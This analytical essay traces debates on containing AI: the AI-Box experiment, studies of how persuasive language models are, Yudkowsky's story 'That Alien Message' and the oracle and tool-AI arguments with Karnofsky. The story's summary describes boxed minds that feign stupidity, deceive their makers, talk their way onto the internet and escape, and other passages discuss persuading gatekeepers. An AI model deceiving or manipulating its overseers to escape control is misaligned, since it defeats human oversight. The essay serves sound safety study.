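Michael Wiik called the idea "ridiculous" the day after the announcement. He asked what the games would prove, and what would happen if the AI player lied, since agreeing to the rules could be the first lie. Yudkowsky had a good answer to the second question. The gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and announces any release to the list, so the AI player can't win by cheating unless the gatekeeper goes along.

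He was more specific than the page about what the games would prove. People kept saying they would build an AI and release it only when it had convinced them it was Friendly. When he answered that it could manipulate them, they said they could not imagine being convinced against their will. The purpose of the games was "to show that they are wrong". This is a modest aim, and two wins partly achieve it, provided the gatekeepers had meant what they said.

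Hal Finney, the programmer who had argued with Hanson about the speed of progress in 1998, found the games fascinating. He would not have believed that firmly committed people could change their minds in two hours, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers really were and what they imagined would happen if the AI got out. He suggested a public conversation before each game, in which other people would question the gatekeeper and offer reasons to keep the AI in. Anyone could then read how firm the gatekeeper had been, which would make a change of mind more impressive.

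Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it the next time. He added it to the page as a reader's recommendation rather than a rule. He also corrected Finney on the length of the game with McFadzean, which had lasted about four hours. McFadzean could have stopped listening after two hours and collected $20, but he stayed. This suggests he was more interested in the conversation than in winning, which is the kind of thing Finney was worried about. A public commitment would have helped by giving McFadzean a reputation to protect as well as a few dollars.

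Colin Hales raised a different objection. He thought the situation could never arise, because an AI would need a deep understanding of people to argue its way out, and a mind could only get this by living in the world. He compared an AI raised in a box to someone learning the piano by correspondence without ever touching a keyboard or hearing a note. If the AI had instead learned outside and its makers had copied it into the box, it was already free.

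Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or to train the AI outside and box it later. He wrote that all of this was "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans can't keep the AI in. Hales replied "No sale" in a second message, which granted that the scenario was nice as a game but argued that isolation would teach an AI to be worth fearing.

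Hales's premise has not held up well. Today's language models learn a great deal about people from text before anyone decides where to run them, and they can be persuasive without having lived among us. His complaint about Yudkowsky's reply is stronger. The games were supposed to supply the clear demonstration, but a human player's win over a volunteer falls well short of one.

Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, proposed running the game as a role-playing scenario, with a committee of gatekeepers or an audience and a story that gave them stronger reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted people to report such games separately. In role-playing, he wrote, both sides should have a fair chance of winning, whereas his experiment could validly have shown that the AI player had no chance.

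### From a human player to a superhuman one

The games directly test one claim, that a person firmly resolved to keep an AI in can't be talked out of it. A single sincere win by the AI player is enough to refute this as a general rule. Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal, and no game between two people can test that.

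The usual argument from the experiment to a superintelligence is that if a human player sometimes succeeds, a much better persuader would succeed at least as often. This is reasonable for the same gatekeeper under the same rules. It doesn't show how much more often, because nobody knows how far persuasion improves with intelligence. A superintelligence might be able to persuade almost anyone, or some people might keep refusing whatever it said. The argument also doesn't hold under different rules, and most serious proposals for a box would use different rules.

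Prisons are a useful comparison, which Arenamontanus credited to a colleague. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because guards work in a system that checks their decisions and punishes disloyalty. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the computers to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another poster noted that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys. Under these arrangements, persuading one person would not be enough to free the AI, even if each person were as easy to persuade as before. Arenamontanus pointed out that people might still act on harmful advice from a boxed AI. The comparison also fits less well if the AI is smarter than the people guarding it, since prisoners are no smarter than their guards.

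Defenders of the page have a second argument, which holds even if the AI rarely succeeds. Suppose an AI has only a 1 per cent chance of persuading its gatekeeper in any one conversation. Over a hundred independent conversations, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 63 per cent. Other safeguards don't help if the person it persuades can switch them off. This is a good argument against relying on one gatekeeper for a long time. Shulman answered that developers can make attempts rarer, for example by building an AI that would not gamble on a small chance of escape when failure would leave it much worse off. That may be possible, but it relies on how the AI makes decisions as well as on restraining it.

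Shulman still supported boxing after losing his game, and said that almost everyone he had discussed it with at the institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did too. He expected boxes to work better for AIs only modestly above human level, but thought they required few resources and might also help with more capable ones. He thought the games provided "a bit of evidence" but did not show that boxing was useless. Newcomers who learned about the subject from the page would not have known that people close to its author held these views.

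### How persuasive AI systems are

In 2002 a human had to play the AI because no machine could hold the conversation. Researchers can now test language models directly. Stetson University's *Bots, Facts, and Persuasion* (2025) drew trial lawyers' attention to a series of experiments in which models talked with people, responded to their concerns and tried to change their beliefs.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports experiments on 19 models and 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Training a model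 specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their statements less accurate.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. This is some evidence against the idea that persuasive power rises steeply with general ability. The result is hard to extend to a superintelligence, though, and the models in the study are well behind current ones.

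In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants gave the answer they were steered towards about 68 per cent of the time with Claude, against 60 per cent with the human persuaders. A model far short of superintelligence did better than people with a financial incentive, so the extrapolation from a human player to a machine looks smaller than it did in 2002.

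Persuasion on a large scale is harder, because people first have to agree to talk. In one set of simulations, persuading a voter with a language model cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but traditional methods were much easier to scale up. This limit does little to protect a gatekeeper, whose job is to talk to the AI.

The participants in both experiments had nothing to guard and had not promised in advance to refuse, and they lost little by changing their minds about a policy or a quiz answer. We also can't infer from an average shift of 16 points how likely a committed person is to say yes. Some participants shifted much more than the average and others hardly at all, so the security of a box with a single gatekeeper depends heavily on who that gatekeeper is.

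## The essay "That Alien Message" (2008)

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, answers the idea that an AI given very little data would never learn enough about people to manipulate them. The gatekeeper on his AI-Box page talks with the AI for hours, but an operator relying on this idea might tell it almost nothing. Colin Hales had made a similar point in 2002, when he argued that an AI raised in a box could not understand people well enough to argue its way out. Yudkowsky interrupts the story partway through to explain its moral. People later cited it against a proposal to test AIs in a sealed simulation, and LessWrong's welcome threads linked to it.

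### The story

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Someone has timed the light from stars all over the galaxy to reach Earth in order. Most people take the changes for a binary message. Within five hours they notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the pattern nearly repeats after 512 groups, so they arrange the groups in a grid. The stars stop changing after 256 rows.

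The grid looks like a picture from a universe with different physics. Two theories survive years of study. Either the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Nobody trusts a complicated theory just because it fits the data, so from time to time a group of bright students sees only the first 32 rows and tries to predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how objects accelerate, which forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

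Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans conclude that the creatures are not very bright and are simulating humanity's universe on a computer. They plan how to persuade the aliens "to let us out of the box" while pretending to be stupid. Most people go into frozen storage while a crew of nine geniuses keeps working. After a million years the aliens provide a way to reply. The humans talk them into granting internet access, read their science and trick one of them into doing laboratory work that gives humanity a way to act in the outer world. The aliens never suspect anything, and Yudkowsky doesn't say what becomes of them.

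The reader learns from the word "box" that the humans stand for the AI and the aliens for its makers, after spending most of the story on the AI's side. One commenter was "completely caught off guard", and another asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. A third replied that this was close, but that the humans in the story were only a fraction as smart and quick as an early AI would be.

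### Three days and half a billion years

The first grid has 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. At 1.005 seconds per bit, it takes about 49 days to arrive. The story lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster. Yudkowsky's example at the 2007 summit was a brain running a million times faster.

The story gives at least one figure for each stage below, and the ratio supplies the rest.

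| Stage | For the humans | For the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the first grid | 49 days | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Gap between the early grids | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| Wait for a way to reply | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
| Studying the aliens and gaining internet access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Exploring the aliens' network | 600,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Whole story | 500 million years | 3 days |

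By these figures, the channel is slow only for the humans, who get one bit a second for a few weeks and then wait ten years for more. By the aliens' clocks, they are sending a picture every five milliseconds, or about 800 million bits a second. That is as fast as a high-rate video feed, and someone trying to keep a machine ignorant would not give it one.

A slow channel can still deliver a lot of information to a fast mind. If the aliens had instead typed to their simulation at 100 bits a second, which is faster than most people type, the humans would have waited about 19 years for each bit. But over three days of the aliens' time, the humans would have received 26 million bits, as much as six grids, and in the story they have worked out most of the physics by the fifth.

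### How much a bit can rule out

Yudkowsky wrote that he occasionally met people who said there was a theoretical limit on how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed, and said the limit is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

For example, suppose a coin is under one of eight cups, all equally likely. If you ask whether it is under one of the first four, either answer rules out four cups, and two more questions of this kind will find the coin. If you ask instead whether it is under the first cup, a yes rules out seven cups but comes only one time in eight, and a no rules out only one cup. On average this question eliminates (1/8 × 7/8) + (7/8 × 1/8) of the probability, or about 22 per cent. A question with a chance *p* of a yes eliminates 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never more than half.

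Three bits can therefore pick out one possibility from eight, and thirty bits can pick one from a billion. Four million bits could in principle pick one from a number of possibilities that takes more than 1.2 million digits to write. Yudkowsky added that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about anything it is not correlated with. The first grid is very repetitive, but even compressed to 1 per cent of its size it would contain about 42,000 bits. For comparison, *The SETI Decrypt Challenge* describes a mock message from space, posted on social media as a puzzle, that fitted two slides of mathematics and four images into about two million bits.

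To describe a reasoner that reaches the limit, Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every possible computer program and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simple explanations count for more. The method predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Yudkowsky was glad that it was only a formalism, since taken literally it would create every computable conscious being inside the calculation.

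Nothing the humans in the story do comes near this limit. Yudkowsky thought that when people heard a quantity was bounded, they assumed the bound was modest. He pointed out that a supernova's power is bounded too, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it.

### Having the data and using it

This is sound, and it refutes the argument that an AI will stay ignorant just because its data are finite. But a high limit doesn't mean the data contain any particular fact. One commenter thought a video of a falling rock would reveal nothing about human psychology, because any number of alien species might have filmed it. Another, Marcello, listed what it might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the fact that its makers see in three colours. The first commenter replied that these facts fit a wide range of psychologies, and so gave little guidance on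 how to manipulate anyone. That seems right, because an AI that wants to persuade a gatekeeper has to know about people, and it will learn much more about them from conversation than from physics.

Even when the data contains the answer, finding it may take too much computation. Two puzzles posted on LessWrong in 2022, inspired by the story, illustrate this. Both asked readers to find the short program that had produced a file. In the first, each number was a simple function of two earlier numbers, and readers solved it quickly. *Challenge* followed as a much harder version. Its program was of similar length but took nearly ten minutes to run, and the puzzle's author would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one". Solomonoff induction would find both programs because it tries every possible program, but a mind with limited computing power might never find the second.

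In 2008, a commenter called Pearson suggested a more direct test: give a limited, workable version of such a reasoner a few frames of a ball and see what it came up with. Pearson didn't expect anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could play this game, either its makers had already solved Friendliness or humanity was as good as dead. The reply didn't address Pearson's proposal, which was about a small program rather than a full AI.

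The humans in the story also start with centuries of science and mathematics and a planet to experiment on. A commenter called Caledonian argued that Einstein's mind would go mad if it ran very fast and saw one picture a decade. Real AIs also start with knowledge, though. A language model has already learned about people from its training, so a narrow channel can't keep it ignorant of them, and Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for these systems without his argument about bits.

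### General relativity from a falling apple

In the most disputed passage, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be seriously considering the theory, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He added that a bent blade of grass might be enough to suggest the theory from the first frame.

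A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in April 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepted that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty.

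Under Newton's law all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples falling side by side is also far too weak to see. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument). To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that there was something out of sight vastly heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

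The evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder to get. It came from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the sun. The post by titotal then revealed that the apple and the grass in its pictures were computer graphics made without general relativity, so an AI that inferred the theory from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

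Several commenters defended Yudkowsky, at least in part. One pointed out that both theories predict almost the same fall, so the frames don't favour either and the choice depends on which is simpler. Newton's theory is easier to simulate, but Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by the length of a description, not by how long it takes to run. Einstein's equations might be just as simple to a mind used to curved geometry. titotal granted that this was defensible for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but said three pictures would not supply that knowledge. The commenter wasn't defending the three-frame claim, and thought Yudkowsky sometimes said more than his larger point needed.

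Another commenter noted that the laws of physics are only a small part of the explanation. A theory also has to describe how those laws produce the picture, through a camera, a planet and an apple, and that description takes far more bits than the laws themselves. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer more complicated laws with a simpler connection to the picture. Someone else asked whether titotal meant an ideal reasoner or a machine that could exist.

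Much of the dispute depends on what "under consideration" means. An ideal reasoner of Solomonoff's kind considers every computable theory, including general relativity, before it has seen a single frame, so in that sense the claim is true but tells us little. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the theory would be reasonably likely, which is more than he wrote. But that is the reading that matters for containment, because an AI can rely only on theories it has reason to believe, and on that reading titotal is probably right.

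Yudkowsky's previous essay, *Einstein's Speed*, supports titotal's position more than the claim about the apple. Yudkowsky argued that Einstein studied the other known laws of physics, learned what such laws are like, and predicted one more, rather than working backwards from the motions of the planets. Yudkowsky counted this as learning from evidence, but the evidence was everything that earlier experimenters had discovered, and a mind with three frames of an apple would have none of it.

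In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different lesson from the same history. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity as a pattern in observations. The theory required a leap to new axioms, which Zahavy believes language models cannot make. This argument is based on how the models work, not on an experiment, but some researchers have tried experiments too.

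张 (2026), in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*, describes for a Chinese newspaper several tests of whether AI can make scientific breakthroughs like Einstein's. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model only on text from before 1900, then described some of the observations that led to modern physics to it. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. However, in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Mullainathan called a real conceptual advance.

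These experiments show that a model can learn from data without finding the underlying law. They are weak evidence about a superintelligence, and a boxed AI would not need to work out general relativity to deceive its operators. titotal also wrote that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the post.

### Speed, patience and motive

Information theory does not determine how fast an AI thinks. With a speed-up of a million instead of 60 billion, three days would give the humans about 8,000 years, and their half a billion years of work would last 500 years in the aliens' time. Eight thousand years might still be enough, but the story doesn't show whether it would be, because Yudkowsky chose a much larger speed-up.

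Speed also helps less with physical work. The humans need about 35 alien minutes to win the aliens' trust and explore their network. They presumably spend most of the remaining time waiting for laboratories and machines that run at the aliens' pace. Attentive operators would have had most of three days to notice something.

The aliens apparently never look inside their own computer, where nine people are running a conspiracy, and they don't seem to have learned anything from earlier, weaker simulations. A commenter called bambi took the lesson to be that we shouldn't build something equal to billions of brilliant people, run it at enormous speed and then ignore it. Another reader agreed but replied that avoiding one dangerous design doesn't make the others safe.

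The humans must also keep a single plan going for hundreds of millions of years without anyone defecting or revealing it. But Yudkowsky gave them an important handicap. The hardware melts whenever they try to build a powerful AI, so they can't create anything much smarter than themselves. A real superintelligence might not have this restriction.

Vinge had already put readers in the place of a fast-thinking prisoner, but in Yudkowsky's story readers don't know at first that they are the prisoners. They follow the decoding as a scientific triumph, and by the time the humans start plotting, it seems reasonable. Nobody in the story hates the aliens, which makes it easier to see how an AI could deceive its makers without resenting them.

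But the story also relies on human motives. Readers accept that the humans want to get out because people generally want to live and be free, though one commenter asked why we would kill our creators at all and guessed that most people would worship them. In the "Standard" discussion of 2001, Yudkowsky had told people not to assume that an AI would share such instincts. To apply the story to an AI, a reader needs a separate argument, such as Omohundro's, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to escape, and Yudkowsky didn't include one.

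An animated version appeared in September 2024. Arthur Frost adapted the script, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. It leaves out the falling apple, and its narrator states the information limit without the words "on average", although a single bit can sometimes rule out far more than half of the possibilities. The narrator also gives the humans a clear reason to leave, which is that the aliens could shut down the simulation at any time. The original only hints at this.

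## The essay "Dreams of Friendliness" (2008) and the reply on tool AI (2012)

Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" doesn't explain why an AI would want to deceive its makers, and people who propose an oracle AI expect that theirs wouldn't. They argue that a machine that only answers questions has no plans that lying would advance, so nobody has to give it good goals. Yudkowsky replied in August 2008 with *Dreams of Friendliness*. More than forty posts and comments link to the essay, some of them under proposals with titles such as "Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?" and "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal". The LessWrong wiki later summarized the essay in one sentence.

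### Oracles on the mailing lists

Billy Brown had raised a related idea with Yudkowsky by email ten years earlier. Brown (1998) agreed that people could not impose lasting constraints on an AI that rewrites itself, and asked why anyone should build something so dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the features Brown wanted to leave out were "too central to useful intelligence to be eliminated". He also wanted to finish an AI before other people developed nanotechnology, which he expected to destroy the world soon after 2000. Both arguments came up again in later rounds, the first being that a limited AI would not be much use and the second that it might be useful but would lose a race.

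The oracle's supporters made their case more fully in December 2005, in the SL4 thread "Passive AI". Michael Wilson wrote that an oracle looked much easier to build than any of Yudkowsky's designs. It would still be "tremendously dangerous", because anyone who asks an oracle for a plan and follows it lets the machine change the world through them. Wilson called making one generally available "hopelessly naive", but thought that careful researchers who built one in secret would reduce the overall risk.

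Wilson was criticising an idea of Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom replied the same day that he had no settled opinion, then explained the idea's appeal. It seemed easier to tell a machine to answer questions within simple limits than to tell it to remake the world as humanity would wish. People might instruct it to find the most accurate answer it could in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print the result on ten pages. They could then ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on building more ambitious AI. Bostrom granted that a foolish user might ask dangerous questions, but replied that the same person would presumably otherwise build a dangerous AI directly.

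The newcomers Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 wanted an AI with no goals at all. Bostrom's oracle has a narrow goal, and he wrote that somebody would first have to find rules to stop it from turning the universe into computer hardware.

### Why an oracle would need a goal

Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". An AI asked for a drug that cures a disease faces an enormous number of possible molecules, almost all of them useless. It has to choose what to read, which ideas to follow up and which candidate to output, and if it improves its own code, it has to judge which version is better. Each of these choices requires a standard. Yudkowsky didn't mind if people called the standard something other than a goal, but he insisted that the AI had to be carrying out a powerful search.

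He thought people overlooked the search because they predict other minds by consulting their own. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you want to answer, even if you don't notice wanting anything. You can answer only because you have a complicated brain, learned as a baby to turn your head, and bought a watch. Someone who imagines an oracle this way pictures a helpful person inside the machine but leaves out everything that makes that person helpful.

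The next step in the argument is that the machine's standard may differ from what its users want. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, an AI that values answering questions fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy ones. An oracle could also do harm through its answer alone. Suppose a sound bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year, and its customers ask an oracle whether it will. "No" would be right 95 per cent of the time, but "yes" might start a panic and so prove right 99 per cent of the time. An oracle that picks the answer most likely to come true, and takes the effect of its answer into account, will say yes and ruin the bank. Commenters in 2012 disagreed about whether an ordinary design would take that effect into account.

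Yudkowsky then asked whether the oracle would think about the consequences of its answers and care about them as its users do. If it doesn't, it won't warn users of a danger they haven't thought to ask about. If it does, somebody has already solved the problem of teaching it human values, which the oracle was supposed to avoid. He added that an oracle able to answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would be as hard to build as the AI in the question.

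In Yudkowsky's experience, people next proposed a box, for which he referred them to the AI-Box Experiment and "That Alien Message". They then proposed giving the AI the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. He pointed out that a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and that tiny disturbances can grow into large ones, as in weather. Such an AI rates an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, so any chance of an outcome worth minus infinity makes the total minus infinity. Every action carries such a chance, so all actions rate equally and the AI has no basis for choosing.

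A large finite penalty would avoid this, but someone would have to specify which effects count and how much. Bostrom's limit on the oracle's circuits would need the same work. Yudkowsky said that making an oracle behave as people imagined was "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", but he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

Most of this is sound. The weak point is an early step, where Yudkowsky moved from the standard a search uses to a goal the whole machine pursues in the world. A chess program searches millions of positions by a strict standard but never tries to get a faster computer. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal of answering questions "has to" lead to subgoals such as acquiring information. That is true of a machine that chooses its own means, but he did not show that every powerful question answerer would do so.

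### Objections in the comments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, disputed this point in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*. He imagined a machine that takes in data, updates a huge set of probabilities and then halts. People would consult it by looking up the probability of one event given another. Legg called it "a really fancy version of GZIP", the file-compression program, because compressing data well requires predicting it well. He saw nothing in it that would make it want more resources.

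Yudkowsky answered that to predict a world with minds in it, the machine would have to model those minds. If someone asked what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the machine might have to run one, and that AI could try to influence the person reading the results. Legg agreed that a machine free to run any program could be a problem, but he had a much simpler method in mind. Yudkowsky then asked whether the simpler machine could work out Newton's laws, since a machine that couldn't would fall well short of what he called an oracle. Legg guessed that it couldn't, although it might approximate their effects, but he thought it would still be valuable for things like predicting financial markets.

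Yudkowsky suggested that a predictor would be either too weak to matter or strong enough to be dangerous. Neither he nor Legg could say where the danger began. A commenter called Vladimir shared Yudkowsky's suspicion of Legg's machine but admitted that he didn't understand important parts of the problem. He wondered why a computer running a complicated algorithm is as harmless as a rock, while some AIs would try to use the world outside their box.

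Another commenter, apparently Denis Bider, told Yudkowsky that "what I proposed is not a superintelligence, it's a tool". It would help people find patterns in data, as Google does, and people would make any improvements to it. A later commenter compared such systems to toasters, which make toast because they can't do anything else, and pointed out that a word processor does nothing until someone types. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a machine answers questions because it has that goal or because its makers built it to do nothing more.

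The best reply to the toaster comparison was that a scientist who notices that a new protein is dangerous will probably not develop it, but an oracle might print the recipe without comment. This part of Yudkowsky's case needs the fewest assumptions, because it holds even if the machine has no goals.

Two comments were about how people would behave and did not depend on any claim about how an AI must think. Tim Tyler argued that an AI that only gives advice is slow because a human has to carry out every step, so its owners would lose to somebody whose AI acts for itself. Legg worried that people would see how much better his predictor could be if it collected its own data, and "before you know it the machine is no longer such a passive machine".

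One reader complained that Yudkowsky had not considered the best possible version of an oracle. Yudkowsky replied that the best version was a Friendly AI that also restricted itself to answering questions. He said he reconsidered the idea about once a year to see how much safety it would add, partly because Bostrom thought it might be important. So he took the oracle seriously as an extra precaution, much as Shulman treated the box. Readers who followed a link to the essay would have found this only far down in the comments.

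LessWrong users kept returning to the idea of an AI without goals. The post *Neutral AI* discussed whether a useful AI could work like Cyc, and whether such an AI would be much safer. Cyc is a long-running project to store common-sense knowledge in a computer. It does nothing until someone asks it a question, then runs a fixed set of routines and stops, whether or not it has found an answer.

### Karnofsky's map program

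Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached the same idea while deciding whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. In May 2011 he discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) continued by email until late June and published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

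Karnofsky sketched a program that worked like Google Maps. It would go through the possible actions one at a time, predict the result of each from a fixed set of data, score the result against what the user had asked for and store the best action. It would then report that action and display its likely consequences, but would not carry it out.

Tallinn had not considered this design. Three days after the call he replied that it was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competition to encourage such setups, since rival groups would want to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. He thought developers would use an early AI as a programmer, because software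 teams are always short of good ones.

Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably be easy to add, and that even without it the program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. But he thought people would not let such a program act until they were "very confident in the safety of doing so". He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, and he called connecting them "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

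Tallinn summed up the optimistic case as three claims: that the first general AI would be a map program, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. He put the chance that all three were true below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky thought their remaining differences were mostly about philosophy and how people would behave, and had little to do with computer science.

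In May 2012 Karnofsky made the argument on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post on why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The post contains his clearest account of the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed programmers to separate the two steps, and so to choose the second. He saw no reason for a tool to mislead anyone, since it is not instructed to bring about a result.

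*Tools versus agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, illustrates the appeal of tool AI. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might propose two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. A person who reads both plans before either is carried out will see that the first is harmful. But this works only if the harm is visible in the summary, and a plan for a new medicine might run to thousands of steps.

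Karnofsky had searched the institute's texts for an answer and found almost nothing. People often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but it defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which is the assumption he was questioning. He also quoted the passage from *Dreams of Friendliness* about deciding how to think. He called it vague and said it did not explain why a powerful search could not run in a program that only displays results.

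Karnofsky was largely right that the texts supporters sent him to answered a different proposal. "Dreams of Friendliness" answers people who think an oracle needs no standard for choosing its answers, but Karnofsky's program has one. The closest thing to a reply was in the comments, where Legg and Yudkowsky had left the matter open. Muehlhauser, who read a draft on the institute's behalf, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and put tool AI in the second group.

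### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky wrote a full reply later in 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He focused on what Karnofsky's short program left out. No machine can go through every possible action, so a real planner has to invent good candidates. For example, mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need 20 moves and to find a method that solves any position in at most 20. They did this by inventing new algorithms and running them on computers. A machine that plans better than humanity would need to do this kind of original research and write its own programs, which makes it far less like a route planner.

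He also thought that the display step was harder than it sounded. If you ask why a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a stretch of DNA that makes a cancer-curing protein, nobody may be able to check the claim from an explanation. Programmers might then design the machine to prefer plans that users understand. But if the machine scores its explanations by what users end up believing, it has begun to select for effects on people. One reader suggested that this could go wrong if someone asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine might give a hopeless forecast that drives the patient to suicide, which would make the forecast true and cost nothing.

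These are good reasons to doubt that a tool is safe merely because it doesn't act. They don't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that they did. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, and that an AI that never rewrote itself would remove one part of the problem. His main practical point was that anyone building a tool AI would need the same specialists the institute wanted to train.

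His defence of the institute's silence was weaker. He argued that tool AI was not an obvious idea, since Good, Vinge, Asimov and several leading AI researchers had each favoured something else. But in 2008 he had written that someone proposed an oracle "every now and then", and had described the usual opening remark. Karnofsky's version was more specific, but it was close enough to this familiar proposal to deserve an answer.

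Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. A computer doesn't ask permission before moving data around in memory, and a car doesn't ask before adjusting the fuel mixture. Factory robots and trading programs act without consulting anyone. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. In most other cases, he argued, getting human advice takes too much time or money, or adds too little.

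In the comments, Karnofsky replied that programmers had often found ways to make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings had blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be hard to explain any of its predictions. Karnofsky accepted that general AI might have to work quite differently from normal software, but still wanted to know what the differences were.

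One reader of the 2008 essay compared Karnofsky and Yudkowsky to people arguing about logic gates. Engineers can use either of two kinds of gate to build any digital circuit, including the other kind of gate. Similarly, Karnofsky thought of an agent as a question answerer with an extra step that acts on the best answer, while Yudkowsky thought of a question answerer as an agent whose goal is to answer. Both constructions are possible, so we can't tell from either what is inside a particular machine.

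### From answers to actions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a program that only answered questions. It was closer to Legg's predictor than to Yudkowsky's oracle. Its developers had first trained a model to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted it to give answers that people liked. The training was a powerful search with a definite standard, as Yudkowsky had said it must be. But the finished model ran a fixed calculation for each piece of text and then stopped, without needing to acquire computers or gather information. It could also explain Newton's laws, and much else that Legg had not expected of a simple predictor.

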